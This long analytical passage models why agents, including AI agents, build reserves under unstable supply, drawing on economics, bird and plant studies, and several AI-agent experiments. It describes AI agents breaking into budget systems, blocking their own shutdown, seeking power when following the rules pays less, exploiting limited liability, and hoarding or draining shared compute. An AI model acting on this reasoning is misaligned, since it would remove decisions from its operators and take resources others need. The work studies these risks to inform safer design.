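An agent's own choices can affect whether it survives. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 90 points per trip on a direct route, with a 1 per cent chance each time that someone in a crowd destroys it, or 80 points on a safe route. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip. But a destroyed robot loses all its later deliveries, so if the robot has to use one route throughout, the safe route gives a higher expected total once there are 23 trips or more. Even a robot with no aversion to risk would therefore choose the safe route if it had enough trips ahead of it.

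A reserve can protect that future even for an agent that values every credit equally and so has no ordinary precautionary motive. Suppose the agent must pay a hosting fee of 1 credit on Tuesday or stop, and will do work worth 5 if it runs. If Tuesday's allowance is certain to be 1, it can spend everything on Monday. If the allowance is equally likely to be 0 or 2, a credit kept from Monday saves Tuesday's work half the time and can be spent the other half. Keeping it is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 on average, compared with 1 for spending it on Monday. The agent therefore keeps one credit, although the average allowance is the same in both cases. Keeping a second would add no protection.

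### The survival bandit

A *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among actions with uncertain payoffs. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, formalised a version in which the agent has a budget and must stop playing when it reaches zero. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, adapt this model to AI agents. Their agent knows the odds of every outcome and maximises its expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds. Each reward also changes its budget:

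new budget = old budget + max(−old budget, reward)

The maximum in this formula clips the agent's losses. If an agent with 10 credits faces a loss of 100, it loses only 10 and then stops. The value of an action is its average clipped reward this round plus the average value of continuing, which counts as zero in outcomes where the budget runs out. Clipping makes gambles look better than they are, but the agent still has a reason to be careful because running out means losing all later rewards.

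Jarne Ornia and colleagues distinguish three kinds of choice. A *risk-neutral* agent picks the action with the highest average reward before clipping. A *survival-driven* agent picks the action most likely to keep it running. A *risk-seeking* agent counts only the good outcomes of each action, weighted by their probability, and ignores how bad the others are. These labels describe the agent's behaviour, and its objective is the same in all three cases.

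With a large enough budget, the agent is risk-neutral. If n rounds remain, a budget of n times the largest possible payoff or loss in a round is always enough, so the agent needs less as the last round approaches.

With a small budget and many rounds left, the agent tends to choose survival. Let β be the least by which the safest action improves the chance of surviving this round, and ε the most reward that it gives up. Let v₁ and v₀ be the highest and lowest values of continuing, across the budgets the agent might have. The agent is certain to choose the safest action if

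β ≥ (ε + v₁ − v₀)/v₁

If continuing is worth between 90 and 100 and the safest action gives up 5, that action must improve survival by 15 percentage points to meet this condition. If the game is much longer and continuing is worth between 990 and 1,000, 1.5 points is enough. Jarne Ornia and colleagues expect this pattern in long games, because an agent usually needs only a few rounds to escape a low budget, but their argument is informal. A companion theorem about survival to the end of the game guarantees that the agent chooses the safest action if the gain in the chance of survival, multiplied by the budget, is at least as large as the returns the agent gives up in the cases where it survives.

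With a small budget and few rounds left, the agent becomes risk-seeking. In the last round it has no later rounds to save for, and it can lose no more than its budget. It is certain to choose the action with the best good outcomes if those outcomes are better than any other action's by at least the amount of the budget.

| | Few rounds left | Many rounds left |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget | Risk-seeking | Survival-driven |
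| Large budget | Risk-neutral | Risk-neutral, but the budget must be larger |

At one point Jarne Ornia and colleagues write that large budgets and long horizons both encourage caution. Their theorems support only the claim about long horizons, and in their closing discussion they correctly link caution to low resources.

Their main example is an assistant whose budget is a user's accumulated satisfaction. It can ask for more detail, which always earns 1. A moderate answer has a 90 per cent chance of earning 10 and otherwise loses 20, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95 per cent chance of earning 10 and otherwise loses 100, for an average of 4.5. With one round left and a budget of 10, clipping limits any loss to 10. The averages become 1, 8 and 9, so the assistant gives the very detailed answer. It would do the same in the last round with any budget below 50.

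In a long enough conversation, an assistant with a small budget asks for more detail, earning 1 per round when it could average 7, until it has built up enough satisfaction that a poor answer won't end the conversation. It would have no need to do this if the moderate answer always earned exactly 7. Unpredictability therefore causes a form of stockpiling, even though the agent's stated objective is neutral about risk. But the assistant stops choosing the risky answer only when the conversation is very long, with the threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. The budget is also only the agent's accumulated score, so the agent never has to choose between spending credits and keeping them, and there is nobody to take them from.

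### When someone else bears the losses

In real life, someone still bears the clipped losses. If a trading agent bankrupts a firm, the agent stops, but its *principal*, the person or company it acts for, may still owe the debts. In the last round of the assistant example, the agent prefers the very detailed answer, but a principal who bears the full losses would prefer the moderate one, because it averages 7 compared with 4.5 for the very detailed one.

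Penalising the disastrous outcome more heavily doesn't solve the problem, because an agent with a budget of 10 loses 10 whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the principal can instead raise the rewards of a safe alternative, provided that the alternative shares no outcomes with the dangerous action. In the example, adding more than 8 to the reward for a neutral response would make asking for detail the best choice. If the agent couldn't ask for detail, the method could fail, because the moderate and very detailed answers both lead to a satisfied user and any bonus for satisfaction would encourage both.

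The principal may also care about a longer future than the agent plans for, so an agent that looks only a few rounds ahead may gamble when its principal would want it to protect the budget. By a rough calculation in the paper, the number of extra rounds the agent must consider before it chooses a safer action is proportional to the value at stake divided by that action's advantage in survival. If the advantage is small, the agent may have to plan much further ahead. Planning further ahead would make it less reckless, but would also give a poorly funded agent more reason to build a reserve.

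### The coin game and five language models

Their last example is a game with two coins. The agent starts with a budget of 1. The safe coin always pays 1, and the risky coin wins or loses 10 with equal probability. The safe coin is better on average if we ignore the clipping, and it can never end the game.

With three rounds, the agent should still start with the risky coin. The calculation works backwards from the last round, where the safe coin turns a budget b into b + 1. If b is 10 or less, the risky coin turns it into either b + 10 or nothing, which averages b/2 + 5. The risky coin is therefore better in that round for any budget below 8.

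If the agent wins the first toss, it has 11 with two rounds left. Playing safe twice would give it 13. Tossing the risky coin again leaves it with 21 or 1. If it has 21, it plays safe and finishes with 22, and if it has 1, it gambles once more and finishes with 5.5 on average. Tossing again therefore averages 13.75, which is better than playing safe. Starting with the risky coin averages half of that, or 6.875. Starting with the safe coin leaves the agent with 2, and the most it can then average is 6.5.

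In a ten-round game, the safe coin is worth 11 and the risky coin is worth 10. The safe coin is strictly better in any game of nine or more rounds.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this game to five language models, all since superseded. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other two were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the prompt, the researchers told each model that it was a rational player who wanted to maximise expected returns, and instructed it to compute for as long as it needed.

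In the ten-round game, all five models chose the safe coin. In the three-round game, the reasoning models chose the risky coin and the other two chose the safe one. When told to answer quickly and intuitively, the reasoning models also chose the safe coin. Jarne Ornia and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models exploit limited liability when they can reason well enough to notice it. They warn that the results are not statistically significant and leave a thorough experiment to future work.

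The split may reflect differences in how the models understood the rules as well as in how well they could reason. The prompt stated that play would stop if the money ran out, but not that the player would be excused any loss beyond the balance. GPT-4o counted the full loss of 10, which makes the safe coin the right choice. o3 assumed that the balance would stop at zero, and calculated the values of both coins correctly. Since the prompt also specified what to maximise, the answers reveal little about what the models would do with a budget of their own.

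The game can't test for excessive caution either, because the safe coin has both the higher average return and the better chance of survival. To test whether a language model would stockpile to avoid running out, the safe option must have a lower average return than the risky one.

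## What the models predict for AI agents in unstable deployments

The models of saving, flexibility and survival give operators some idea of what resources agents will hold when their budgets fluctuate or their tools keep failing. The predictions in the table below assume that agents choose well and are inferred from models of households, firms, gamblers and idealised agents. Trained AI systems may behave differently.

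| Form of instability | Size of the reserve | Flexibility of the reserve | What the prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable budget | Larger | Little change | The agent is prudent, can't borrow, or must stop if it runs out |
| Changing tasks | Larger if the amount needed is uncertain | Greater if the kind of resource needed is uncertain | The agent learns what it needs before it has to commit |
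| Expiring or revocable credits | Smaller with a fixed expiry date; with random losses, smaller if relative risk aversion is below 1 and larger if it is above 1 | Lower if tools are safer to hold than credits | The agent has no safer place to keep its savings |
| Random shutdown | Smaller, mainly because the agent expects less time | Lower | The agent can't influence the shutdown, and a reserve doesn't help it to keep running |
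| Unreliable tools | Larger if essential tasks may need retries; otherwise unclear | More backup tools, fewer options that rely on faulty ones | The price of making actions reliable |
| Unknown odds | Larger if the agent plans for the worst case; otherwise little change, or smaller while it experiments | Greater if it expects to learn before committing | How the agent treats odds it doesn't know |

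The prediction for unreliable tools comes from treating retries as a need risk. Suppose an agent must finish ten tasks, each requiring one successful call to a tool. Each call costs 1 credit, and one in five fails on average. The agent will use 12.5 credits on average, but it needs to start with 16 for a 97 per cent chance of finishing. If the tool always worked and cost 1.25 credits per call, 12.5 would be enough.

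Most deployments combine several kinds of instability, and their effects can cancel out. In Carroll and Toche's model, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps the same target reserve if its risk of losing its allowance rises from 1 to 5 per cent per period and the operator introduces an 11 per cent chance of shutdown. Someone who watched only the reserve would think the agent had ignored both changes.

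### Other ways to deal with uncertainty

A reserve may not be the most efficient way for an AI agent to protect itself. Suppose an agent's daily need for credits has a standard deviation of 4, and it keeps 8 credits above its average need to cover two standard deviations. If the agent loses 0.1 units of value a day in undone work for each idle credit, it loses 0.8 units a day by holding the reserve.

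The agent could improve its forecast, perhaps by checking tomorrow's task queue. A forecast that halves the standard deviation also halves the reserve, so it is worth up to 0.4 units a day. Better forecasting won't help with needs that nobody can foresee.

An agent can also ask its principal for credits when a need arises. It then needs a reserve only to cover the wait for an answer. If needs arise evenly and independently through the day, a six-hour wait requires 4 credits and a 15-minute wait about 0.8. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at LinkedIn that works partly this way. Its agents build machine-learning models on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips commonly used for AI. When an agent needs human help, the system alerts the responsible team by chat and pauses the task without holding any GPUs.

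Insurance would pay out only when the need arose, but the insurer has to know that a claim is genuine. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, study people whose needs are private, so no contract can depend on them directly. A principal who can read an agent's logs can check its needs better than such an insurer could, though the agent could still exaggerate them.

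The agent could also try to control the source of the uncertainty. It might do this harmlessly, by signing a long contract with a provider, or it might break into the system that sets its budget. Holding a reserve causes a loss every day, whereas gaining control may take only one large effort. Permanently removing a loss of 0.8 units a day is worth 0.8/(1 − γ). That is 8 units to an agent with γ = 0.9 and 80 units to a more patient agent with γ = 0.99, which therefore has much more reason to seek control.

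Asking is probably the easiest choice for most AI agents, because sending a message takes few resources and there is usually a principal to answer it. Most households have nobody to ask, so models of household saving may overstate how much an AI agent would keep. Controlling the source matters most for safety, because an agent that sets its own budget or blocks its own shutdown has taken those decisions away from people, while an agent with 8 spare credits still depends on its operator's decisions.

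Whether an agent would attempt this depends partly on how good its legitimate options are, as Joe Carlsmith argues in an essay on the conditions for AI power-seeking. The agent in the earlier example would risk a position worth 0.6 for one worth 0.7 only if the chance of failure was below one in seven. If a steadier budget raises the value of keeping to the rules from 0.6 to 0.65, the chance of failure must be below one in fourteen. Another inference from this model is that an unstable deployment could encourage power-seeking by making it less worthwhile to keep to the rules, even if power itself is no more useful than before.

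### When a reserve takes something from others

A reserve gives an agent power over others if they want the same resource, there isn't enough for everyone, and they can't use what the agent is holding. Reserved GPUs meet the last condition, but money in a bank account often doesn't, because other customers can still rent the computers it could pay for until the agent spends it. Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026), in *ComputeWise*, gave AI agents exclusive use of simulated GPUs for research tasks. The agents left the GPUs idle 26 per cent of the time and spent another 22 per cent on work the answer didn't need. On a crowded cluster, other users would have lost that time even though the agents gained nothing from it.

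Computing time can't be saved for later, so agents can also crowd each other out without holding any reserve. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) considers a simple case in which agents repeatedly decide, without being able to communicate, whether to request a unit from a supply with a fixed capacity. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents compete for cheap GPU hours and can pay a fee to guarantee their priority. Two agents could end up fast-tracking each other and delaying the rest without any explicit agreement. Across the study's competitive settings, telling agents to behave fairly often failed to stop this kind of exploitation.

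The stakes also depend on which resource the agent controls. Levinstein and Rushing point out that controlling one of Jupiter's moons might be crucial to some goals but would not give an AI system control over humanity's fate. They think a system might turn to aggressive methods if it saw people as a real threat to its survival, and that the outcome would be very bad for people if the system needed large amounts of a raw material they also need.

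### Rushes on a shared supply

When several agents draw on one supply, each has to consider what the others will take. Klumpp and Su (2024), in *Stockpiling and Shortages*, model households that each need one unit of a good per period, such as a week's toilet paper. The price is fixed, and the store receives the same delivery every period. If the delivery covers everyone's needs, no household stockpiles in equilibrium, where each does the best it can given what the others do. Stockpiling this week makes sense only if the shelves will be empty next week. That requires households to stockpile next week as well, and so on, so their stockpiles would have to grow for ever.

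A small shortfall is enough to change this. If deliveries meet a share m of the total need and every household tries to keep z units at home, a trip to the store fails with probability

(1 − m)^(1/z)

With a 1 per cent shortfall, 1 per cent of trips fail if households keep one unit, 10 per cent if they keep two, and 40 per cent if they keep five. In the long run, 1 per cent of households go without each week, however much they all try to store.

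Most of the harm occurs while households are filling their cupboards. In one of Klumpp and Su's examples, the shortfall is only 0.05 per cent, and keeping one unit and keeping six are both equilibria. If every household switches to six, 83 per cent of shopping trips fail in the first week, and welfare over the first 13 weeks is more than 27 per cent lower than before the shortage.

In this model, stockpiling causes some of the unpredictability. Deliveries stay constant once the shortage has begun, but what each household can get at the store depends on chance because of how much the others are trying to hold. If AI agents share a fixed pool of credits that is slightly too small, they could create the same problem for each other. An operator who saw them stockpile might blame an unstable supply even though the supply was steady.

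Advance warning can make a rush to stockpile worse. Noda and Teramoto (2024), in *A dynamic model of rational "panic buying"*, simulate a month in which shopping becomes more difficult. Panic buying is most severe if consumers learn of the difficulty a few weeks ahead, because they have time to buy early, and each purchase leaves less for the others. In a severe panic, this crowding makes the welfare loss more than five times as large. Announcing next month's maintenance on a computing cluster might cause a similar rush to submit jobs early.

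Language-model agents can overuse a shared supply even when they cannot hoard it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model share an energy reserve that renewed itself fastest when half full. They instructed each agent to keep its own electricity service running and let it request only enough to cover its current shortfall. The agents preserved the reserve when their total demand did not exceed its fastest renewal rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, the reserve averaged 39 to 58 per cent below the half-full level, depending on the model. The agents could have avoided this by switching off some flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

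The experiment varied scarcity without random changes in supply, so it doesn't show that unpredictability makes agents take more. Agents can also take too little. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that agents left capacity unused even when they had evidence that it had grown.

### Sharing a reserve

Agents that share a reserve can hold much less in total if their needs don't all rise at once. An agent whose need has a standard deviation of 4 credits holds 8 credits on its own to cover two standard deviations. If 100 such agents have independent needs, high and low needs partly cancel, so their total need has a standard deviation of 4 × √100 = 40 credits. Covering two standard deviations then takes 80 credits, or 0.8 per agent.

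If every pair of agents' needs has the same correlation, ρ, a pool of n agents must hold

8 × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]

credits per agent. For 100 agents, this is 2.6 credits at a correlation of 0.1 and 5.7 at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1, it is 8, and pooling saves nothing. Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem, because at a correlation of 0.1 the figure never falls below 2.5. Copies of one model that use the same cloud provider may well have correlated needs, since an outage would affect them all and they would tend to react in the same way.

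*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents train language models on a shared cluster of 64 GPUs. Each agent could hold up to 16 GPUs at a time, so giving each its own 16 would have taken 160. The agents' budgets totaled 10,000 GPU-hours, more than the 9,216 that 64 GPUs can supply in the 144 hours of the experiment's first stage, but the agents used 6,905. Sharing worked because they didn't all use their full budgets, but queues, job limits and technical problems took up much of their time.

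Diamond and Dybvig's model of a bank shows why a pool that owes more than it can pay at once is open to a run. In one example, 100 agents each put 1 credit into a pool, where it is still worth 1 credit after one day but becomes 2 after two days. A quarter of the agents will need their credits after one day, but no agent knows in advance whether it will be one of them. If their utility is −1/c, the best arrangement pays 1.28 credits to each agent that withdraws early and 1.81 to each agent that waits. This insures the agents against an early need without anyone having to check whether the need is real.

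But if all 100 agents try to withdraw early, the pool can cover only 78 withdrawals. An agent with no early need still does better by withdrawing if it expects more than about 56 withdrawals. Expecting a run is therefore enough to cause one, even if the agents' needs and the pool's assets haven't changed. In Klumpp and Su's model, by contrast, households benefit from stockpiling only if there is a real shortage.

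The pool can prevent the run by suspending withdrawals after the 25th. The remaining agents then know that their 1.81 credits are safe. If the number of agents with early needs is uncertain, a fixed limit will sometimes turn away agents that need their credits early. Diamond and Dybvig show that government deposit insurance can do better in that case.

### Design choices and their side effects

A guaranteed minimum supply, with a quick way to ask for more, looks like the best starting point. It removes much of the reason to save and makes following the rules more attractive. But a guarantee moves risk to someone else. If ten agents share a supply that is equally likely to be 90 or 110 credits, and nine of them are guaranteed 10 each, the tenth gets either 0 or 20. Guarantees can also encourage carelessness. As Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* explains, deposit insurance makes depositors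 less likely to run but can lead banks to take excessive risks, because risky investments no longer scare depositors away. An agent that can always count on emergency credits may likewise be less careful about its budget.

Shared reserves lower the total that agents need to hold, but they bring queues, possible runs and shortages that affect everyone at once. An agent should also have less reason to hold on to a GPU if it loses little by giving it up. In the LinkedIn system, agents release GPUs when they are idle, and the company's other work can reclaim GPUs even while agents are using them. The agents' files and experiment history remain available, so an interrupted agent can resume later. Ray and colleagues did not set out to test whether this makes agents less likely to hold on to GPUs.

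Caps on stockpiling work best if they apply to everyone. Klumpp and Su's analysis implies that, in the example where keeping one unit and keeping six are both equilibria, a purchase limit of one unit causes no hardship, because no household wants more once the others stop stockpiling. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that shared governance has to enforce such limits, because agents that respect a shared resource soon lose out to others that don't. Agents might get round a cap by spreading credits over several accounts or buying specialised tools. Limiting how much an agent can draw on a bad day could backfire, because, like a borrowing limit, it gives the agent a reason to save in advance.

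Expiry dates stop a reserve from growing indefinitely. Agents should know the dates in advance, since cancelling credits at random can lead some agents to save more. Even so, agents will probably spend wastefully just before the deadline or switch to tools and data that don't expire. Similarly, when Pakhomov and colleagues told agents to keep every GPU busy, the share of GPU time that went to unneeded work rose from 21 to 26 per cent.

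A short horizon gives an agent less reason to save or to seek control. In Carlsmith's example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers but not have time. Klumpp and Su find that less patient households tend to stockpile less. But an agent with a short horizon may neglect anything that has to last longer. In the survival model of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, agents with small budgets gamble when few rounds remain. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how self-interested users would treat the energy reserve when demand was 20 per cent above its fastest rate of renewal. The users preserved the reserve with γ = 0.95 but drained it with γ = 0.90. Short horizons are therefore safer in agents with their own budgets than in agents that share a resource others will need later.

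## Observations of animals, households and firms

The predictions so far are about savers that choose well. Researchers have also measured what birds, plants, households and firms store when supplies are unreliable.

### Fat and hidden food in small birds

Body fat keeps a bird alive when it finds no food, but the extra weight slows its escape from predators and increases the energy it needs. Nettle, Andrews and Bateson (2016), in *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans*, model this trade-off for an animal that burns 1 unit of energy per period. It finds food with probability p and can then eat up to 10 units. It may starve if its reserves fall below 2 units, and each extra unit it carries adds 1 per cent to its risk of dying from other causes. If food is certain, the animal does best to start eating only when its reserves fall to 2 units. It should start at 4 units when p = 0.8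 and at 7 when p = 0.4.

Lowering p makes food scarcer as well as less reliable. But even at p = 0.4 the animal could eat four units per period on average, four times what it burns, so it stores fat to survive the gaps between meals. It would also need to store fat if it knew exactly when the gaps would come. A good experiment therefore has to separate the effects of how much food there is, how irregularly it arrives, and how well the animal can predict it.

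Nettle and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which Ekman and Hake gave captive greenfinches either unlimited food or the same total quantity at unpredictable times of day. Ten of the eleven birds gained weight on the unpredictable schedule, and the leanest birds responded most. Models of saving predict the same pattern for savers whose prudence falls with wealth.

*Body mass regulation in response to changes in feeding predictability* (Cuthill et al., 2000) reports an experiment that changed the predictability of starlings' food while holding its average amount and average variability constant. Starlings with less predictable food gained more mass during the day and were heavier at dusk. Results from a test day, when all the birds had the same feeding experience, showed that they were responding to more than one day's conditions.

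Some birds can also hide food, which doesn't add to their weight. One hypothesis was that these birds would respond to a greater risk of starvation by hiding more food instead of getting fatter. Pravosudov and Grubb (1997), in *Management of fat reserves and food caches in tufted titmice*, found that captive titmice hid more food and also got fatter when their food became unpredictable. Birds that started lean tended to add more fat, and birds that started fatter tended to hide more food.

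Bateson and Pepper (2023), in *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*, report that food-insecure starlings typically gain only about 3 per cent in weight. In the four experiments of *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption*, the birds gained weight within a week while eating less than before, so they must have been using less energy. In a separate 19-week experiment, starlings gained about 2.7 per cent but regrew feathers more slowly, and their telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, shortened faster. This is stockpiling in the sense used here, because the birds seem to have built up their reserves by putting less energy into maintaining their bodies.

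Zebra finches don't show this response, and a harsh enough environment can reverse it in starlings. According to Bateson and Pepper, starlings gained weight when experimenters unpredictably cut their feeding time by 29 per cent, but lost weight when the cut was 40 per cent. Savers may want a larger reserve but lack the resources to build one.

### Irregular food and unpredictable food

Most of these experiments compare irregular food with a steady supply. Only a few compare irregular food that birds can predict with irregular food they can't. The table lists four such comparisons in starlings. The first three come from Bateson and Pepper's review, and the third is the experiment in *Can starlings use a reliable cue of future food deprivation* (2018). The fourth comes from *Ability to predict irregular periods of food deprivation improves body-weight regulation* (Parker, Nolan and colleagues,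 2025).

| Predictable schedule | Unpredictable schedule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No food in the second half of every hour | A 50% chance of no food in each half-hour | More weight gain on the unpredictable schedule, which also had longer gaps |
| No food for the same 4 hours each day | No food for 4 hours at a random time | Similar weight gain |
| A change in the light before each 5-hour fast | The same change in the light, unrelated to the fasts | Similar weight gain, but the birds didn't use the light to prepare |
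| A green food bowl before each 5-hour fast | A green food bowl, unrelated to the fasts | Similar rate of gain, but birds on the unpredictable schedule were heavier overall |

Parker and colleagues' experiment is the most informative, because their birds did learn the signal that food was about to be removed. They kept 16 starlings for 32 days and removed each bird's food for five hours on half of those days. For eight birds, the inside of the food bowl was green for an hour before every fast. The other eight saw the green bowl just as often, but it did not predict when they would fast.

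The researchers expected the birds with a useful warning to eat more during that hour. Those birds ate less but also lost less weight during the fast, probably because they had already begun to save energy. The warning therefore reduced the reserve they needed, much as a better forecast would reduce the number of spare credits an agent needs.

The evidence on reserves is less clear. After the researchers allowed for how recently each bird had fasted, the birds without a useful warning were heavier, as the theory predicts. But both groups gained weight at about the same rate, 1.9 per cent on average over the experiment. Each group had only eight birds, so the difference in weight could partly reflect chance differences between the birds in each group, although the groups didn't differ significantly at the start.

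Irregular food clearly leads starlings to store more. Cuthill and colleagues' result suggests that unpredictability increases storage further, while the other comparisons are ambiguous. Bateson and Pepper suggest one reason why this added effect might be small. If irregular food was usually also unpredictable in the starlings' ancestral environment, they may have evolved to respond to irregularity alone.

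### Rank and theft

A bird's access to food also depends on other birds. Nettle and colleagues report that low-ranking willow tits carry the most fat, and that they lose weight when experimenters remove the dominant birds from the flock. Dominant birds can push others away from food, so their own supply is safer and they need less fat. A large reserve can therefore be a sign that a bird has little control over others.

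Theft exposes a bird to stock risk. Models had predicted that birds would respond to theft by hiding less food and carrying more fat. Lucas and Zielinski (1998), in *Seasonal variation in the effect of cache pilferage*, tested this with Carolina chickadees by removing a quarter of their hidden seeds every half-hour, a rate that would leave less than a third of a store after two hours. The chickadees hid a larger share of their seeds and gained less weight than they did without theft. In summer, theft did not change the share they hid.

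Lucas, Pravosudov and Zielinski (2001), in *A reevaluation of the logic of pilferage effects*, revised the model to account more fully for how birds spend their time. If theft is rare, a bird can make up its losses by hiding more food. This takes time and energy, so beyond a certain rate of theft the bird does better to rest, and it hides less. Hiding should therefore peak at an intermediate rate of theft. If the bird has nowhere safe to rest, it should hide less food as theft increases, even when theft is rare.

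This resembles the opposing income and substitution effects that stock risk has on a household's saving. But the chickadees' losses were more steady than random, so the experiment mostly shows how they respond to a lower average return on storage.

### Seeds in the desert

Bet-hedging theory predicts that annual plants should keep a larger share of their seeds dormant where success varies more from year to year. The Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* summarises long-term records from Tumamoc Hill in Arizona that support this prediction. Researchers followed ten species for 22 years and found that those with more variable reproductive success had a smaller share of their seeds germinate on average. The variation came mainly from rainfall, and some species are much more sensitive to it than others.

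Species differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that variability caused the dormancy. Gremer and Venable ran a more demanding test in *Bet hedging in desert winter annual plants* (2014), using field data to calculate the best share of seeds to germinate for each of 12 species. The calculated shares closely matched the observed ones, but only when the model allowed for competition between plants. *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals* (Clauss and Venable, 2000) compares populations of a single species along a rainfall gradient. It points out that simple models usually predict one best share for each population, but real seeds also respond to conditions at the time of germination.

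Plants also risk losing what they store. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* notes that the value of delaying germination depends on how likely dormant seeds are to die underground. Dormancy is a good hedge against drought only if enough seeds survive to germinate in the next good year.

### Food insecurity and human weight

Nettle and colleagues propose that people have inherited a similar response and store more fat when their access to food is uncertain. They call this the insurance hypothesis. They combined 125 studies and found that people who reported food insecurity had 21 per cent higher odds of high body weight than those who did not. The difference was about 50 per cent for women in high-income countries and close to zero for men. It was also close to zero in low- and middle-income countries, where there were fewer studies.

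Studies that found no effect appeared less likely to be published. A standard correction for this reduced the overall difference from 21 to about 13 per cent. Adjusting for income and social position changed the result little, which is some evidence that poverty alone doesn't explain the link. But food-insecurity questionnaires cover both running out of food and worrying about it, so they don't separate unpredictability from shortage.

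Nettle and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the result in poorer countries. If the available food is low in energy, people can't build up fat between shortages, even if it would benefit them. In Trinidad and Tobago, for example, food-insecure people weren't heavier than others, but they were more likely to say they were trying to gain weight. The sex difference is harder to explain. Extra weight may have been more harmful to men in the past, but the parameter values that stop men in the model from responding to food insecurity also make them extremely thin. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis can only partly explain obesity.

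No experiment has exposed people to food insecurity as a whole, but Bateson and Pepper describe some that varied only the regularity of meals. For two weeks, participants ate either six meals a day or an irregular number between three and nine, with the same total energy. On the irregular schedule, they burned less energy digesting food but didn't gain a significant amount of weight. The researchers told them the schedule in advance, so the meals were irregular but predictable.

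### How much households save as a precaution

Economists broadly agree that households save more when their income is riskier, but not on how much more. Ventura and Horioka (2025) list some of the larger estimates in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?* Skinner (1988) attributed 56 per cent of household saving in the United States to income risk, and Dardanoni (1991) attributed more than 60 per cent in the United Kingdom. Carroll and Samwick (1998) attributed between 32 and 50 per cent of the wealth in their American sample to income risk. Kennickell and Lusardi got a much lower figure from a survey that asked Americans how much they wanted to hold for emergencies. The answers came to about 8 per cent of total net worth.

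The first two figures are shares of saving, which is what households add to their wealth each year, and the others are shares of accumulated wealth. Carroll and Samwick's figure is the share of wealth that households hold because they face more risk than the safest group, so it depends on how safe that group is. Skinner's 56 per cent comes from a model that uses estimates of income risk. When he compared households by occupation, he found that self-employed people and salespeople, whose incomes are risky, saved less than others.

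Estimates of precautionary saving also depend on which households are sampled. Business owners have risky incomes and a lot of wealth, but they hold much of that wealth to run their businesses. Hurst, Lusardi and colleagues argue in *The Importance of Business Owners in Assessing the Size of Precautionary Savings* (2010) that pooling business owners with other households inflates the estimates. After allowing for this, they found that precautionary saving against income risk made up less than 10 per cent of household wealth.

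Job choice biases the estimates in the other direction. Cautious people tend to choose secure jobs, and they also tend to save more in any job. Comparing secure and insecure workers can therefore miss a real effect of risk, which may be why Skinner's salespeople saved so little.

*Precautionary Savings and Self-Selection* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln, 2005) uses German reunification in 1990 to address the problem that cautious people tend to choose safe jobs. German civil servants have very secure jobs. West Germans could choose the civil service for that reason, but East Germans had chosen their occupations under a communist state in which nearly all jobs were secure. Reunification then made some of those jobs much riskier than others, so comparing civil servants with other workers is closer to an experiment in the East than in the West. The researchers found that cautious people's preference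 for safe jobs was strong enough to bias ordinary estimates of precautionary saving appreciably downwards. It also reduces the total that households save as a precaution, because the people who would save most against risk tend to avoid risky jobs.

Even an unbiased estimate of how job risk affects saving may not measure a response to unpredictability. Ventura and Horioka point out that losing a job can only lower a worker's income, so a higher risk of unemployment also lowers average income. In their example, a saver with quadratic utility, and so no prudence, receives 20 now and has an even chance of receiving 20 or nothing later. The saver saves 5, and would save the same amount if certain to receive 10 later, so all of the saving comes from the lower average income.

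Insurance reduces saving, as the models predict. Kantor and Fishback studied about 7,000 American households from 1917 to 1919, when states were introducing compensation for workplace accidents. Households that could expect higher benefits after an accident cut their saving and insurance purchases by about a quarter. As with unemployment, this drop reflects two changes, because the benefits made income after an accident both steadier and higher.

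### When life or property is insecure

The economist Joel Slemrod compared industrialised countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) and found that private saving was lower where more people thought a world war was likely. Where the share of people who held this belief was 10 percentage points higher, the saving rate was about 4 points lower. This could reflect termination risk, but it could also reflect stock risk, because a war could destroy the savings and leave the saver alive. Countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

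Marshall's peasant, who saw no point in saving what a stronger neighbour might take, has a closer modern parallel in Kenya. Dupas and Robinson, in *Why Don't the Poor Save More?* (2013), gave some members of savings groups a metal box with a lock and key for money they meant to spend on health. These people spent 66 per cent more on preventive health products than a comparison group did. Having a safer place to keep money led people to save more, as the theory of stock risk allows when savers aren't very risk-averse, but this explains only part of the difference. The box also set the money apart for a purpose, which made it easier to resist temptation and refuse relatives.

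### Corporate cash

Firms also hold reserves. Bates, Kahle and Stulz, in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?* (2009), found that cash rose from 10.5 per cent of the average American industrial firm's assets in 1980 to 23.2 per cent in 2006. They attribute much of the increase to riskier cash flows. Cash holdings rose more in industries where volatility had increased most.

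Cash holdings also grew because firms held fewer inventories and did more research and development, which is hard to finance with loans. The fall in inventories means that firms partly swapped specialised resources for a general-purpose one, so the growth in cash overstates the growth in total reserves.

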